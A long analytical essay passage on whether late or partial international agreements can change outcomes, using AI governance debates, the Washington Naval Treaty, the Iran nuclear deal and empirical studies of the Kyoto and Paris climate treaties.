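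In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom is impatient partly because he counts only the interests of people already alive. Most of them will die within decades, so they have a lot to gain from a technology that might extend their lives. If future generations count too, the permanence of a catastrophe matters much more. Bostrom acknowledges that from this wider perspective even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction.

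### Hard cases

Climate change combines both kinds of harm. Coral reefs, ice sheets, ocean currents and frozen ground are more likely to suffer permanent damage the higher temperatures climb and the longer they stay above 1.5°C, according to the Mail & Guardian's account of UNEP's 2026 report. Scientists use the term "tipping points" for the limits beyond which such systems keep changing by themselves.

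Suppose, again only for illustration, that an ice sheet will begin to collapse irreversibly if peak warming reaches some unknown threshold, equally likely to be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5°C. Within that range, lowering the peak by 0.1°C reduces the chance of collapse by 5 percentage points. It also reduces the damage from heat, whether or not it saves the ice sheet. A climate treaty can therefore both reduce harm and shape an outcome. Because there are several tipping points, further emissions cuts would still be worthwhile after one is crossed. The time spent above a limit also matters, which is why UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, told Fortune that the world should first limit the peak and then shorten the period above 1.5°C.

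An agreement that only changes who builds a dangerous AI capability first is harder to classify. Suppose it restrains one group of developers, and a competitor outside the agreement builds the capability in year 4 instead. A graph of AI capabilities would look the same with or without the agreement. If the other developers catch up within months and everyone ends up with similar systems, the order matters little. But if the first developer can use its lead to set rules that others cannot later undo, the agreement has changed who sets those rules.

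The competitor may also be less careful. If it has a one-quarter chance of having adequate safeguards in year 4, compared with one third for the developers in the agreement, then the agreement has shaped the outcome for the worse by making a safe end state less likely without changing the date.

Finally, an agreement may provide extra time that nobody uses. If all safety work stops during the extra year, the chance of being ready stays at one third, and a disaster that was going to happen comes a year later. Ord's mathematics gives a way to value this delay. He draws the value of humanity's existence as a curve over time, so the area under it is the total value, and represents a delay by shifting the whole curve to the right. If humanity's end depends on its own technology, the end moves as well, and a one-year delay adds roughly one more year at today's level of wellbeing.

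An extra year for everyone alive is a great benefit, but it does not change what happens afterwards. A delay can even leave people worse off if something outside human control fixes the end date and life would have kept improving until then, because they gain another year at today's level but lose a better one at the end.

Delay can therefore shape an outcome only if something else changes while it lasts. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists postponing irreversible decisions as one way to steer humanity's long-term future, because postponement can change how people make them. The people who use the time need not be the ones who negotiated the delay. While the oilfield in the earlier example is closed, engineers may develop a cheaper source of energy, and companies may then have no reason to reopen it. In that case the treaty would have helped prevent the emissions, even though its negotiators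 had planned only to postpone them.

Even time well spent has no effect unless someone acts on the results. Bostrom makes this point about safety tests, which help only if the people in charge will let the results affect whether they deploy a system. An AI company that finishes its safeguards during the extra year but releases the model without them is no better off than if it had never built them.

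## The argument that late or partial agreements only reduce harm

An agreement is late if governments make it after the main investments and rivalries are in place. Critics of AI treaties expect any agreement to be late, partial or both, and they think this limits what it can achieve. Their argument has four premises.

1. Steering a technology requires acting before companies and states make their main commitments to it.
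2. States agree that a technology is dangerous only after they have made those commitments.
3. A late agreement must satisfy the interests that momentum has created, so it asks little of them.
4. A partial agreement leaks, because the restricted activity moves to places or actors outside it.

The critics conclude that such agreements reduce the harm without changing the course. The first two premises restate the Collingridge dilemma, and the other two explain why governments that try anyway get weak results.

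If we read the premises as laws without exceptions, they would rule out a useful late agreement on AI, but a single counterexample would refute them. They are much easier to defend as tendencies, but then they imply only that late agreements usually disappoint.

### Acting before the main commitments

The battleship race after the First World War is a good test of the first premise because governments were already deeply committed to it. The United States was building a new generation of the largest and most heavily armed warships of the time, and President Woodrow Wilson wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world". Japan responded with plans for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. The historian John Maurer writes in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* that Japan's naval budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921,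 almost a third of the national budget. Britain was also preparing to build new ships.

In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan immediately stop building battleships and other capital ships. He named the ships each navy should scrap. Less than three months later, five countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), which contains the treaty's text, limits each country's total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers.

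| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

To meet these limits, the Americans gave up 30 capital ships, the British 23 and the Japanese 17, including unfinished and planned ships. The three navies had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make most of the surplus ships unfit for combat, and eighteen months to finish scrapping them. All five countries abandoned their capital ship building programmes, except for a few permitted ships and later replacements. Governments stopped the race even though the shipyards had the workers, the designs and, in many cases, half-built hulls.

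Some of the competition moved to smaller warships. The treaty did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers or submarines a country could own. It only capped each of these ships at 10,000 tons and their guns at 8 inches, and navies soon began competing to build cruisers of exactly that size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on limits for these smaller ships, but the London Naval Treaty of 1930 set some.

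The treaty limited aircraft carriers too, but navies owned so few that they had plenty of tonnage left to build more. Each country could also turn two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers, and the United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers, the Lexington and Saratoga. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a history published by the US Navy, conclude that these rules played a significant role in the carrier's later rise.

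So a late treaty helped to change the course of naval technology, though probably not as its negotiators intended. It is harder to say how much of the change depended on the treaty, because aircraft were improving quickly in the 1920s and carriers would probably have overtaken battleships eventually without one.

The limits on capital ships did not last, and Maurer calls the Washington agreement "but a truce". Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which expired two years later. Japan then secretly built the Yamato class, the most powerful battleships in the world, and in 1941 it attacked the American and British fleets.

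A defender of the four-premise argument could therefore say that the treaty only reduced harm, by saving money and postponing the race. That is a reasonable description of the result, but the treaty failed because power in Japan passed to people who wanted a bigger navy, not because governments had acted too late in 1922. In 1936, rebellious soldiers murdered Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister who had resisted higher military spending. A treaty signed before the race began would have faced the same change of government.

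The case refutes the strict claim that governments cannot stop a race once they are committed to it, but it gives less reason to think that they can stop one permanently. Governments were also the only important buyers of battleships, so they could end the race by cancelling their own orders, whereas most AI spending is private.

### When states agree on a danger

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, defends a version of the second premise in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, published in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, on 31 March 2025. He argues that preventive agreements, made before companies develop and deploy very powerful AI, are nearly impossible. He thinks no major AI power wants an agreement that the others could accept, and that many proposals wrongly treat the problem as a coordination puzzle in which a clever enough design could satisfy everyone.

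Leicht starts with the United States because most frontier models come from there and it controls much of the chip supply. If Americans wanted to restrict AI, they could mostly do so through their own laws. The country has no AI standard that it wants others to adopt, and what it wants from its allies, such as help with manufacturing or military bases, has little to do with AI safety. Leicht also thinks American foreign policy has changed since the 20th century, when the country made concessions to its allies in order to lead them. He expects the United States to prefer hard bargaining with one country at a time.

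He says less about China and admits that he isn't an expert on its internal politics. He argues that a Chinese proposal would fail without equally strong American support, because the United States would distrust any country that joined, and other countries would not risk losing access to American chips and models. Checking an agreement would also be hard for both powers to accept, because outsiders might need access to secret parameters and training methods. This makes an AI treaty more like a disarmament treaty than like the technical standards countries have agreed on for civil technologies.

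Middle powers such as Britain and France have little leverage, and their governments tend to know less about AI than those of the United States and China, which they would like to restrain. Leicht adds that the two larger powers could see any middle-power initiative as an attempt to catch up. Britain started a series of international summits on AI safety in 2023 but lost control of the agenda as more countries took an interest. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the organisers "excised" discussion of risk, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. Participating organisations had to use hotels around the city to present their work on security threats and company safety policies.

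Even if these incentives improved, Leicht sees a second obstacle, which is that governments disagree about how important AI is. He cites an American plan from January 2025 that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. Governments that understood what was at stake, he argues, would have fought over their places, but India and the European Union hardly did. This supports his view but doesn't prove it, because the outgoing Biden administration had announced the plan a week before leaving office, and some governments may have expected it to disappear, as it did that May.

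Governments' judgements also change while diplomats negotiate. Leicht's example is the EU AI Act, which began as a technical law about consumer products. When AI became a major public issue, governments started to treat the law as economic policy with some consequences for security. It also became important enough to affect elections, so ministers and heads of government took over from technical advisers. They saw little reason to trust bargains that others had made with different priorities, and the law almost failed. Leicht expects an early AI treaty to run into the same problem, since talks that began with deepfakes or copyright might end up being about military power.

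The AI Act did pass, however. The European Commission's first draft in 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators added them after the public began paying attention. Growing concern threatened the early bargain, but it also made the law broader. Leicht's account understates the advantage of having an early draft for legislators to amend.

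Leicht does not conclude that governments should give up. He expects them to reach narrow agreements in reaction to events, and suggests four possible triggers:

- AI helps someone create a pathogen or carry out a major cyberattack.
- Dangerous systems spread to rogue actors.
- An AI arms race becomes too expensive for the countries leading it.
- Economic disruption leads to mass migration.

He imagines many small agreements rather than one large one, with national leaders settling the terms at emergency summits. He also warns that decisions made this way can be terrible. In his account, anger at Germany led the winners of the First World War to sideline experts when they wrote the Treaty of Versailles, which helped to destabilise Europe. To prepare for AI, he wants experts to brief likely mediators, such as Switzerland and Qatar, and to write short proposals that leaders could adopt separately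 during a crisis.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a later paper from the think tank Chatham House, similarly argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious. It compares the responses to the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. These responses worked best when experts had a leading role and the necessary institutions and monitoring already existed. The paper predicts that attempts to build them from scratch after a crisis will fail.

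If a reactive agreement needs existing institutions, someone has to build them before the crisis, so the choice between preventive and reactive agreements is less sharp than it appears. A country that refuses a binding treaty today might still agree to share information about incidents.

Leicht largely accepts that states agree late, but he rejects the conclusion that late agreements achieve nothing. The dialogue between the United States and China is an early test of his forecast. An agreement that comes too late to prevent a limited accident can still prevent a worse one if the accident persuades governments to act before companies build far more capable systems.

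The strict form of the second premise is false. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, the superpowers agreed not to station nuclear weapons in orbit, and neither had yet done so. But they gave up something neither badly wanted, which is hardly true of frontier AI.

### What a late agreement can ask for

The third premise is that those who want weaker rules tend to gain bargaining power as more people profit from AI. Chatham House reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to $175 million. France and Germany successfully pressed for weaker rules on the models covered by the AI Act because of concerns about competitiveness. At the United Nations, which usually works by consensus, negotiators may keep weakening a text until everyone can accept it.

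The Washington treaty required major concessions despite similar pressures. Britain's most senior admiral, David Beatty, had vowed to resign rather than surrender naval supremacy to the United States. But the cost of the naval race had also created powerful opponents. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and newspapers that normally supported the navy demanded cuts. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, told his new navy minister that the admirals "must be told to go to hell" if necessary.

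Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had championed his country's naval expansion but could no longer see how to pay for it. The United States could best afford to continue, but Congress pushed a reluctant President Warren Harding into calling the conference. If the other countries refused his offer, Harding planned to blame them and win support for building the ships. The threat was credible because the American economy was the largest in the world.

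Negotiators still had to satisfy the interests that the naval race had created, and they did so by offering compensation as well as by limiting the treaty's demands. The limits broadly kept the navies in their existing order. Japan wanted 70 per cent of American strength in capital ships and accepted 60 per cent only after the United States and Britain had promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

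The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is a more recent example. Iran already had thousands of centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for reactors or, at much higher levels, for weapons. It agreed to run only 5,060 of them for ten years in return for sanctions relief. It also agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it for fifteen years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Iran removed over 13,000 centrifuges, about two-thirds of its total, stopped enrichment at its underground Fordow site and gave inspectors more access.

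The usual measure of success is breakout time, or how long Iran would need to produce enough material for one nuclear weapon. Before the negotiations it was two to three months, and under the deal it was about twelve months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). The deal took effect in January 2016. Leicht notes that Iran mostly complied and that both China and Russia supported the deal.

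But the United States withdrew in May 2018. A year later Iran said it would no longer respect the limit on its stockpile, and inspectors confirmed on 1 July 2019 that the stockpile had exceeded the limit. By December 2020 breakout time had fallen to three or four months. Iran cut back the inspectors' access in February 2021. Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

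The United States and Iran then went to war in 2026. A memorandum to end the fighting called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). By November, President Trump was considering new strikes, and the two sides still disagreed about the uranium and inspectors' access, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026).

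Leicht considers the deal perhaps the most useful model for AI because it dealt with one risk from one country. The deal shows that a late agreement can demand the removal of expensive equipment that already works. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, critics objected that many of the limits would expire, so the deal would only delay the programme. They might have been right, but a change in American policy ended the deal in practice years before the first major limits were due to expire.

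The third premise is stronger for AI than for either case. Battleships earned no revenue, and sanctions made Iran's nuclear programme a burden on its economy. Frontier AI already earns its developers billions of dollars, and governments hope it will make their countries richer, so a treasury that wants to save money is less likely to support restraint. That could change if investors lost confidence or accidents became expensive, but a treaty that offered nothing in return would face more resistance than Hughes did.

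### Where the restricted activity goes

Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity to places or actors that an agreement does not cover. For carbon, economists measure it as the increase in emissions outside the agreement divided by the cut inside it. If members cut 100 million tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 14 million as a result, the leakage rate is 14 per cent and global emissions still fall by 86 million tonnes.

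A climate agreement that covers only some countries can raise emissions in the others, an effect called leakage, in two main ways. A steel company that faces a carbon price may lose sales to foreign competitors or build its next plant abroad. Members that burn less coal and oil also push down world fuel prices, which encourages other countries to burn more. But leakage can be negative if members develop cleaner technology that the rest of the world then adopts.

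In 2014 Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined the results of 25 economic studies and found that estimates of leakage typically ranged from 5 to 25 per cent, with an average of 14 per cent. A charge on the carbon in imports reduced the average to 6 per cent. Some models give much higher figures. In 2005 Mustafa Babiker obtained a rate of up to 130 per cent under certain assumptions about industry, and a rate above 100 per cent would mean that the policy raised global emissions. All these figures come from models rather than from the leakage that researchers have measured under Kyoto. On the typical estimates, a partial climate agreement still reduces global emissions, but by less than it would without leakage.

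The Washington treaty included rules against leakage. Members could not build warships above the treaty's size limits for other countries, or give or sell their own warships to foreign navies. These rules helped keep battleships from spreading to outsiders, but did not stop members from building more cruisers for themselves.

An AI agreement could leak in both ways. If some countries adopted a compute cap, a frontier developer could train in a data centre elsewhere, and its researchers could join foreign competitors. Members that bought fewer chips would leave more for everyone else. Developers inside the agreement could also look for improvements the cap did not cover, such as more efficient training methods or more computing time for a finished model to work on each answer. If someone published the parameters of a restricted model, the model could spread across borders almost immediately.

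However, some features of AI would limit leakage. Many countries can mine coal or make steel, but only a few companies can supply the most advanced chips. If the countries where those companies operate joined the agreement, outsiders would struggle to replace the lost supply. Many developers also learn from the leaders' models and published methods, so slowing the leaders might slow their followers.

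A percentage is still a poor guide when the harm has a threshold. In the earlier example, a dangerous capability would arrive in year 4, and adequate safeguards were equally likely to take any time from two to eight years. Suppose an agreement keeps its members from developing the capability until year 6. If nobody outside the agreement develops it sooner, the chance of having safeguards ready in time rises from one third to two thirds.

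Suppose one outside developer can reach the capability in year 5. The chance of being ready is then only one half, even if the outsider uses the safeguards as soon as they exist. That one developer removes half the benefit, however small its share of the world's AI research. If it could reach the capability in year 4, the whole benefit would be gone. But if the members also restricted its access to chips and delayed it from year 5 to year 5.5, the chance of being ready would rise to about 58 per cent.

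## What Kyoto and Paris did to emissions

Emissions have kept rising through more than thirty years of climate treaties, as critics of late agreements often point out. The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as the year before, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of UNEP's latest *Emissions Gap Report*. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016.

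Emissions are near their record, but the treaties may still have worked, because a policy can succeed while emissions rise if they would otherwise have risen faster. Growth has slowed, and if emissions had kept growing at the earlier rate, the 2025 total would have been about 5 billion tonnes higher. These numbers don't show how much of that difference the treaties caused.

Emissions can also fall for reasons unrelated to a treaty. *International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026) cites a UN figure that 37 countries cut their emissions by 22 per cent during Kyoto's first period, against a target of 5 per cent. Much of that fall took place in Eastern Europe, where heavy industry collapsed soon after 1990, Kyoto's baseline year. Russia had promised only to stay at its 1990 level, so it could have met its target with no climate policy. The recession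 of 2008–09 then lowered emissions further.

### Building a counterfactual

To judge a treaty, researchers need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without it. The simplest approach is to compare countries that had targets with countries that did not. Suppose emissions rise from 100 to 102 in the first group and from 100 to 110 in the second. The treaty's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, a reduction of 8 units. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the treaty.

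That assumption is hard to defend for Kyoto because governments chose whether to ratify, and a country whose emissions were already stable had less to lose by accepting a limit. Researchers have tried three main ways to deal with this problem.

In *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?*, Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso (2015) used matching to compare countries that had targets with similar countries that did not, using data on 170 countries from 1992 to 2009. They estimated how likely each country was to accept a target, given the growth of its economy, population and emissions. They paired each country that had a target with the country without one whose likelihood was closest, and compared how their emissions changed. Countries with targets emitted about 7 per cent less carbon dioxide on average. They also emitted less for each unit of economic output, so the effect did not come only from slower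 growth. Matching can't correct for differences that nobody has measured, such as how much voters care about the environment.

An instrumental variable makes a country more likely to accept a target but has no other connection with its emissions. It works a little like a lottery that assigns targets by chance. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, used membership of the International Criminal Court. Governments that join one demanding treaty often join others, and a court for war crimes has no direct effect on emissions. In a sample of 40 countries, they found that Kyoto targets lowered domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. However, governments that support international courts may also support climate policy, so they might have cut emissions without Kyoto. The sample was also unbalanced, since only 12 countries had no target.

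The third method, synthetic control, builds an artificial comparison country out of several real places. For any year after the treaty,

estimated effect = actual emissions − (w₁ × emissions of place 1 + w₂ × emissions of place 2 + …),

where the weights w are zero or positive and add up to 1. Researchers choose the weights so that the mixture tracks the real country as closely as possible before the treaty. If a country's emissions were growing by 1 per cent a year, for example, an equal mix of one place growing by 2 per cent and another not growing at all would track it well. If the mixture later reaches 108 while the country reaches only 104, the estimated effect of the treaty is a reduction of 4 units.

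Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, applied this method to 15 major Western emitters. They built some of their comparison countries from American states, which are rich and industrialised but never had a Kyoto target because the United States did not ratify. Because it is unclear when Kyoto should have begun to affect emissions, they tried three start dates: its adoption in 1997, each country's ratification, and its entry into legal force around the start of 2005. They found no significant and lasting effect in any of the 15 countries. In the published version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017), they word the result slightly more cautiously, as "very little evidence" of a reduction among the major emitters.

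### Why the Kyoto studies disagree

Almer and Winkler think the earlier estimates of 7 to 10 per cent reflect trends that began before Kyoto, not an effect of the treaty. Before Kyoto, emissions were roughly stable in the countries that later had targets and were rising quickly in most others. If those trends continued, with emissions staying at 100 in the first group and growing from 100 by 3 per cent a year in the second, the second group would reach about 116 after five years. In a simple difference-in-differences calculation, the treaty would appear to have prevented 16 units of emissions, even though neither trend had changed. When Almer and Winkler balanced the earlier trends, the estimated effect disappeared.

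That is a serious objection, but their own method has a different weakness. It tests one country at a time, and national emissions vary with the weather, fuel prices and the economy. Suppose a synthetic country's emissions typically differ from the real country's by 6 per cent even when no treaty is involved. A true effect of 7 per cent would then be hard to distinguish from chance. If the errors in 15 countries were independent, the error in their average would be 6/√15, or about 1.5 per cent, and the same effect would be easy to detect. Almer and Winkler did detect the collapse of the Soviet bloc in Poland's emissions, but that was a much bigger shock than Kyoto.

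In *The Kyoto protocol*, Nada Maamoun (2019) used a version of synthetic control to estimate the effect on all the ratifying industrialised countries together. Maamoun found that their emissions were about 7 per cent below a "No-Kyoto" scenario, and called this "a hidden success". Averaging across countries makes a small effect easier to see, but it doesn't remove errors that the countries share. The European Union, for example, was also opening its electricity markets and promoting renewable energy during these years, partly for reasons other than Kyoto.

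| Study | Main method | Sample | Estimated effect on carbon dioxide emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aichele and Felbermayr | Instrumental variable | 40 countries | About 7% lower |
| Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso | Matching | 170 countries, 1992–2009 | About 7% lower |
| Almer and Winkler | Synthetic control, country by country | 15 major Western emitters | Very little evidence of any |
| Maamoun | Generalised synthetic control | 153 countries, 1995–2012 | About 7% lower |
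| Nguyen and colleagues | Staggered difference-in-differences | 197 countries, 1990–2020 | Lower after Kyoto, unclear after its second round |

The newest of these studies, by Nguyen and colleagues, accounts for countries ratifying in different years. But it measures the effect of ratifying Kyoto, which most developing countries did without accepting any target. It is hard to see why ratification alone would have cut those countries' emissions, so the result may partly reflect other changes at the time.

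The three studies that found a 7 per cent reduction examine many of the same countries and could share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A modest reduction still seems more likely than none, because Maamoun found one using a method that corrects for much of the bias from earlier emissions trends.

The countries with targets produced roughly 8.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a little over a quarter of the world total. If Kyoto reduced their emissions by the estimated 7 per cent, they would otherwise have emitted about 9.1 billion tonnes a year, and the treaty avoided some 3 billion tonnes over its first five-year period. By UNEP's ratio of 0.1°C for every 200 billion tonnes, this would have lowered peak warming by less than 0.002°C.

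### Production that moved abroad

Even that small benefit depends on the emissions not having moved to other countries. To check this, Aichele and Felbermayr looked at carbon footprints, which count the emissions from making everything a country consumes, wherever the factories are. They found that Kyoto targets lowered domestic emissions but not footprints. If a country's factories emit 7 tonnes less and its net imports account for 7 tonnes more, its footprint stays the same. In a later study of trade between pairs of countries, they found that having a target raised the carbon content of a country's imports from countries without one by around 8 per cent.

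This is much worse than the 5 to 25 per cent leakage that most economic models predict. But China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, months before the European Union ratified Kyoto. China's exports grew rapidly while European climate policy became stricter, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Kyoto's targets were also mild, and probably gave most companies little reason to move.

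Another limit of all these studies is that they compare countries with one another, so they miss any effect Kyoto had on every country at once. If Kyoto helped make clean technology cheaper, for instance, emissions would fall both inside and outside the treaty, and the comparison would show no difference. Almer and Winkler acknowledge that measuring the total effect would require a "twin Earth" without the treaty. Although the studies are good evidence of how much Kyoto reduced harm in the countries it bound, they therefore provide little evidence of whether it helped shape the outcome.

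### Pledge, review and ratchet

Paris relies on national pledges, outside review and the expectation that each new pledge will go further than the last. Negotiators call this expectation a ratchet.

The 2025 round of pledges tested this system. Countries had to submit plans for 2035 by February 2025, and 95 per cent missed the deadline (Tandon and Keating, 2025, *UNEP*, Carbon Brief). By September, 64 parties had submitted or announced new pledges. Only 13 countries, with less than 1 per cent of global emissions, had updated their targets for 2030, and no member of the G20 group of large economies had strengthened its 2030 target.

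About two thirds of countries have submitted new pledges, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary of its latest report. If countries carry them out in full, global emissions in 2035 will be 11 to 15 per cent below the 2025 level. UNEP's lowest remaining path back to 1.5°C requires a 45 per cent cut.

On that path, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and have about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. UNEP says the world can no longer keep the overshoot of 1.5°C below 0.1°C. Returning to 1.5°C would also require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere this century, and nobody knows whether removal on that scale is possible.

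The outlook is still better than it was before Paris. The table shows UNEP's projections of warming this century. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from UNEP (2025), and those for 2026 from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

| Date of projection | Current policies continue | Countries also meet their pledges | Countries also meet their net-zero targets |
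|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of Paris, 2015 | Just below 4°C | – | – |
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C | 1.9°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 1.9°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C | 2.1°C |

The size of the improvement depends on the starting point. An article in the Vietnamese magazine *Tạp chí Môi trường* about UNEP's 2025 report gives a starting point of 3 to 3.5°C, probably because that range includes the pledges countries had made for the Paris conference. The drop from that range to today's 2.6°C is 0.4 to 0.9°C, and countries have not yet carried out most of the pledges behind the newer figure.

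The projections got worse in 2026. Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the UNEP report, blamed both the United States' withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions, according to The Straits Times' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action, UN chief warns*. The withdrawal has a fairly small effect. The research group Climate Action Tracker estimates in *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) that removing the American pledge and net-zero target adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming.

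Domestic policy may matter more than formal exit from the Paris Agreement. Membership did not stop the United States from reversing its policies before its exit took effect. In 2025, UNEP raised its projection of American emissions in 2030 by 1 billion tonnes, mainly because of those reversals, according to Tandon and Keating. American emissions also rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's.

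### What lowered the projections

UNEP credits Paris with a "pivotal" role in the improvement since 2015, as Tandon and Keating report. The methods that economists used on Kyoto can't test this claim well, because nearly every country joined Paris. The fall in projected warming, from just below 4°C under 2015 policies to 2.8°C under today's, can't all be credited to the treaty, because governments would have changed some of their policies anyway.

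Cheaper technology explains part of the fall. Since 2015, solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, while fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters expected, according to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair. Yamide Dagnet of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, attributed the progress in clean energy to "economics, security and health concerns", according to allAfrica. A government that wants to rely less on imported gas might build wind farms without any treaty.

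National policies explain part of it too, and UNEP finds evidence that they reduce emissions. But that doesn't show that Paris led governments to adopt them. China, for example, has promoted solar panels and electric cars partly to build new export industries and clean its air. A treaty can strengthen such policies by giving ministers a deadline and investors a sign of where governments are heading, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

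Some of the changes in projected warming come from better data and methods rather than changes in emissions. According to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), projected warming if countries meet their pledges was about 0.3°C lower than a year earlier. New methods accounted for 0.1°C of this, and the American withdrawal was expected to cancel another 0.1°C, leaving about 0.1°C from new pledges and policies elsewhere.

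The starting figures are also revised. The 2025 report put 2024 emissions at 57.7 billion tonnes, and the 2026 report puts them at about 58.5 billion. The revision, 0.8 billion tonnes, is several times larger than the reported change between 2024 and 2025, and the margin of error for 2025 is 5.5 billion tonnes.

Projections also differ between teams. Climate Action Tracker projects 2.7°C under current policies, up from 2.6°C in its earlier assessments, and attributes the increase mostly to revised data. A UNEP report in September 2026 gave 2.6°C, according to Argus Media, a month before the *Emissions Gap Report* gave 2.8°C. A change of 0.1 or 0.2°C from one year to the next is therefore weak evidence of whether the treaty is working. The fall of more than 1°C in projected warming since 2015 is too large to dismiss as a result of revised data or differences between teams.

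If Paris accounts for even a tenth of that fall, it lowered projected warming by about 0.1°C, dozens of times the estimate for Kyoto above. But this benefit is less secure because it depends on policies that future governments could reverse, whereas any reduction from Kyoto took place years ago.

### What governments decided in Antalya

The parties to the climate treaties met in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026 for COP31, their annual conference. They failed to agree on the main political text, the proposed Antalya Pact, after almost 50 hours of extra negotiations, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

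The main dispute was over whether to repeat a 2023 commitment to move away from fossil fuels. The final draft did not mention fossil fuels, although it endorsed capturing carbon from power plants and factories. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that refused to support it. Sources in the Turkish presidency gave a different account, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. They said Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and the EU had then objected to provisions on trade.

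Conference decisions require consensus, so a single country can block one, as Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* explains. This strengthens oil-exporting countries' position, but in Antalya the countries that wanted a stronger text used the same power. The EU argued that reaching consensus did not justify a weak result, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*.

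Governments did agree on less prominent matters, which Hürriyet Daily News counts as 36 agenda items and Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* counts as 46 decisions. Governments adopted guidance on international carbon markets and moved a fund for adapting to climate change from Kyoto's rules to Paris's. The national pledges remain in place because they do not depend on the annual text. The failure in Antalya was a political setback, but even success would not have required any country to cut its emissions further.

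### High compliance and shallow duties

Countries keep most of their treaty promises, even when nobody punishes them for breaking one. Some scholars concluded in the early 1990s that treaties needed practical help and persuasion more than enforcement. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom disagreed, arguing in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is high largely because most treaties require little. The important measure is a treaty's depth, or how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it.

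Suppose a government saves $1 billion by breaking a shallow rule and $10 billion by breaking a deep one, and the other members can impose a penalty worth $3 billion. The government will keep the shallow rule and break the deep one. If negotiators foresee this, they will write only the shallow rule and every country will comply, but we won't be able to tell from that compliance whether the treaty changed anyone's behaviour.

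The national pledges under Paris show why compliance is a poor measure. According to Tandon and Keating, Türkiye and Russia are on course to cut emissions by more than they pledged, while Britain and Canada are likely to miss their targets. A country can beat its pledge by choosing an easy one, so this doesn't mean Türkiye and Russia have better climate policies.

Kyoto imposed stricter obligations on some countries and had a formal penalty for missing targets. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus another 30 per cent of it, in the next period. But it could avoid the penalty by leaving the treaty or by refusing a target for the next period. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below 1990 levels, but they were well above those levels when it announced its withdrawal in 2011.

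A much broader review also points to enforcement. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2022) combined 224 studies of treaties in fields from human rights to security. It found that trade and finance treaties consistently worked, but that treaties in other fields mostly did not. In those other fields, enforcement was the only design feature that showed potential to make treaties more effective.

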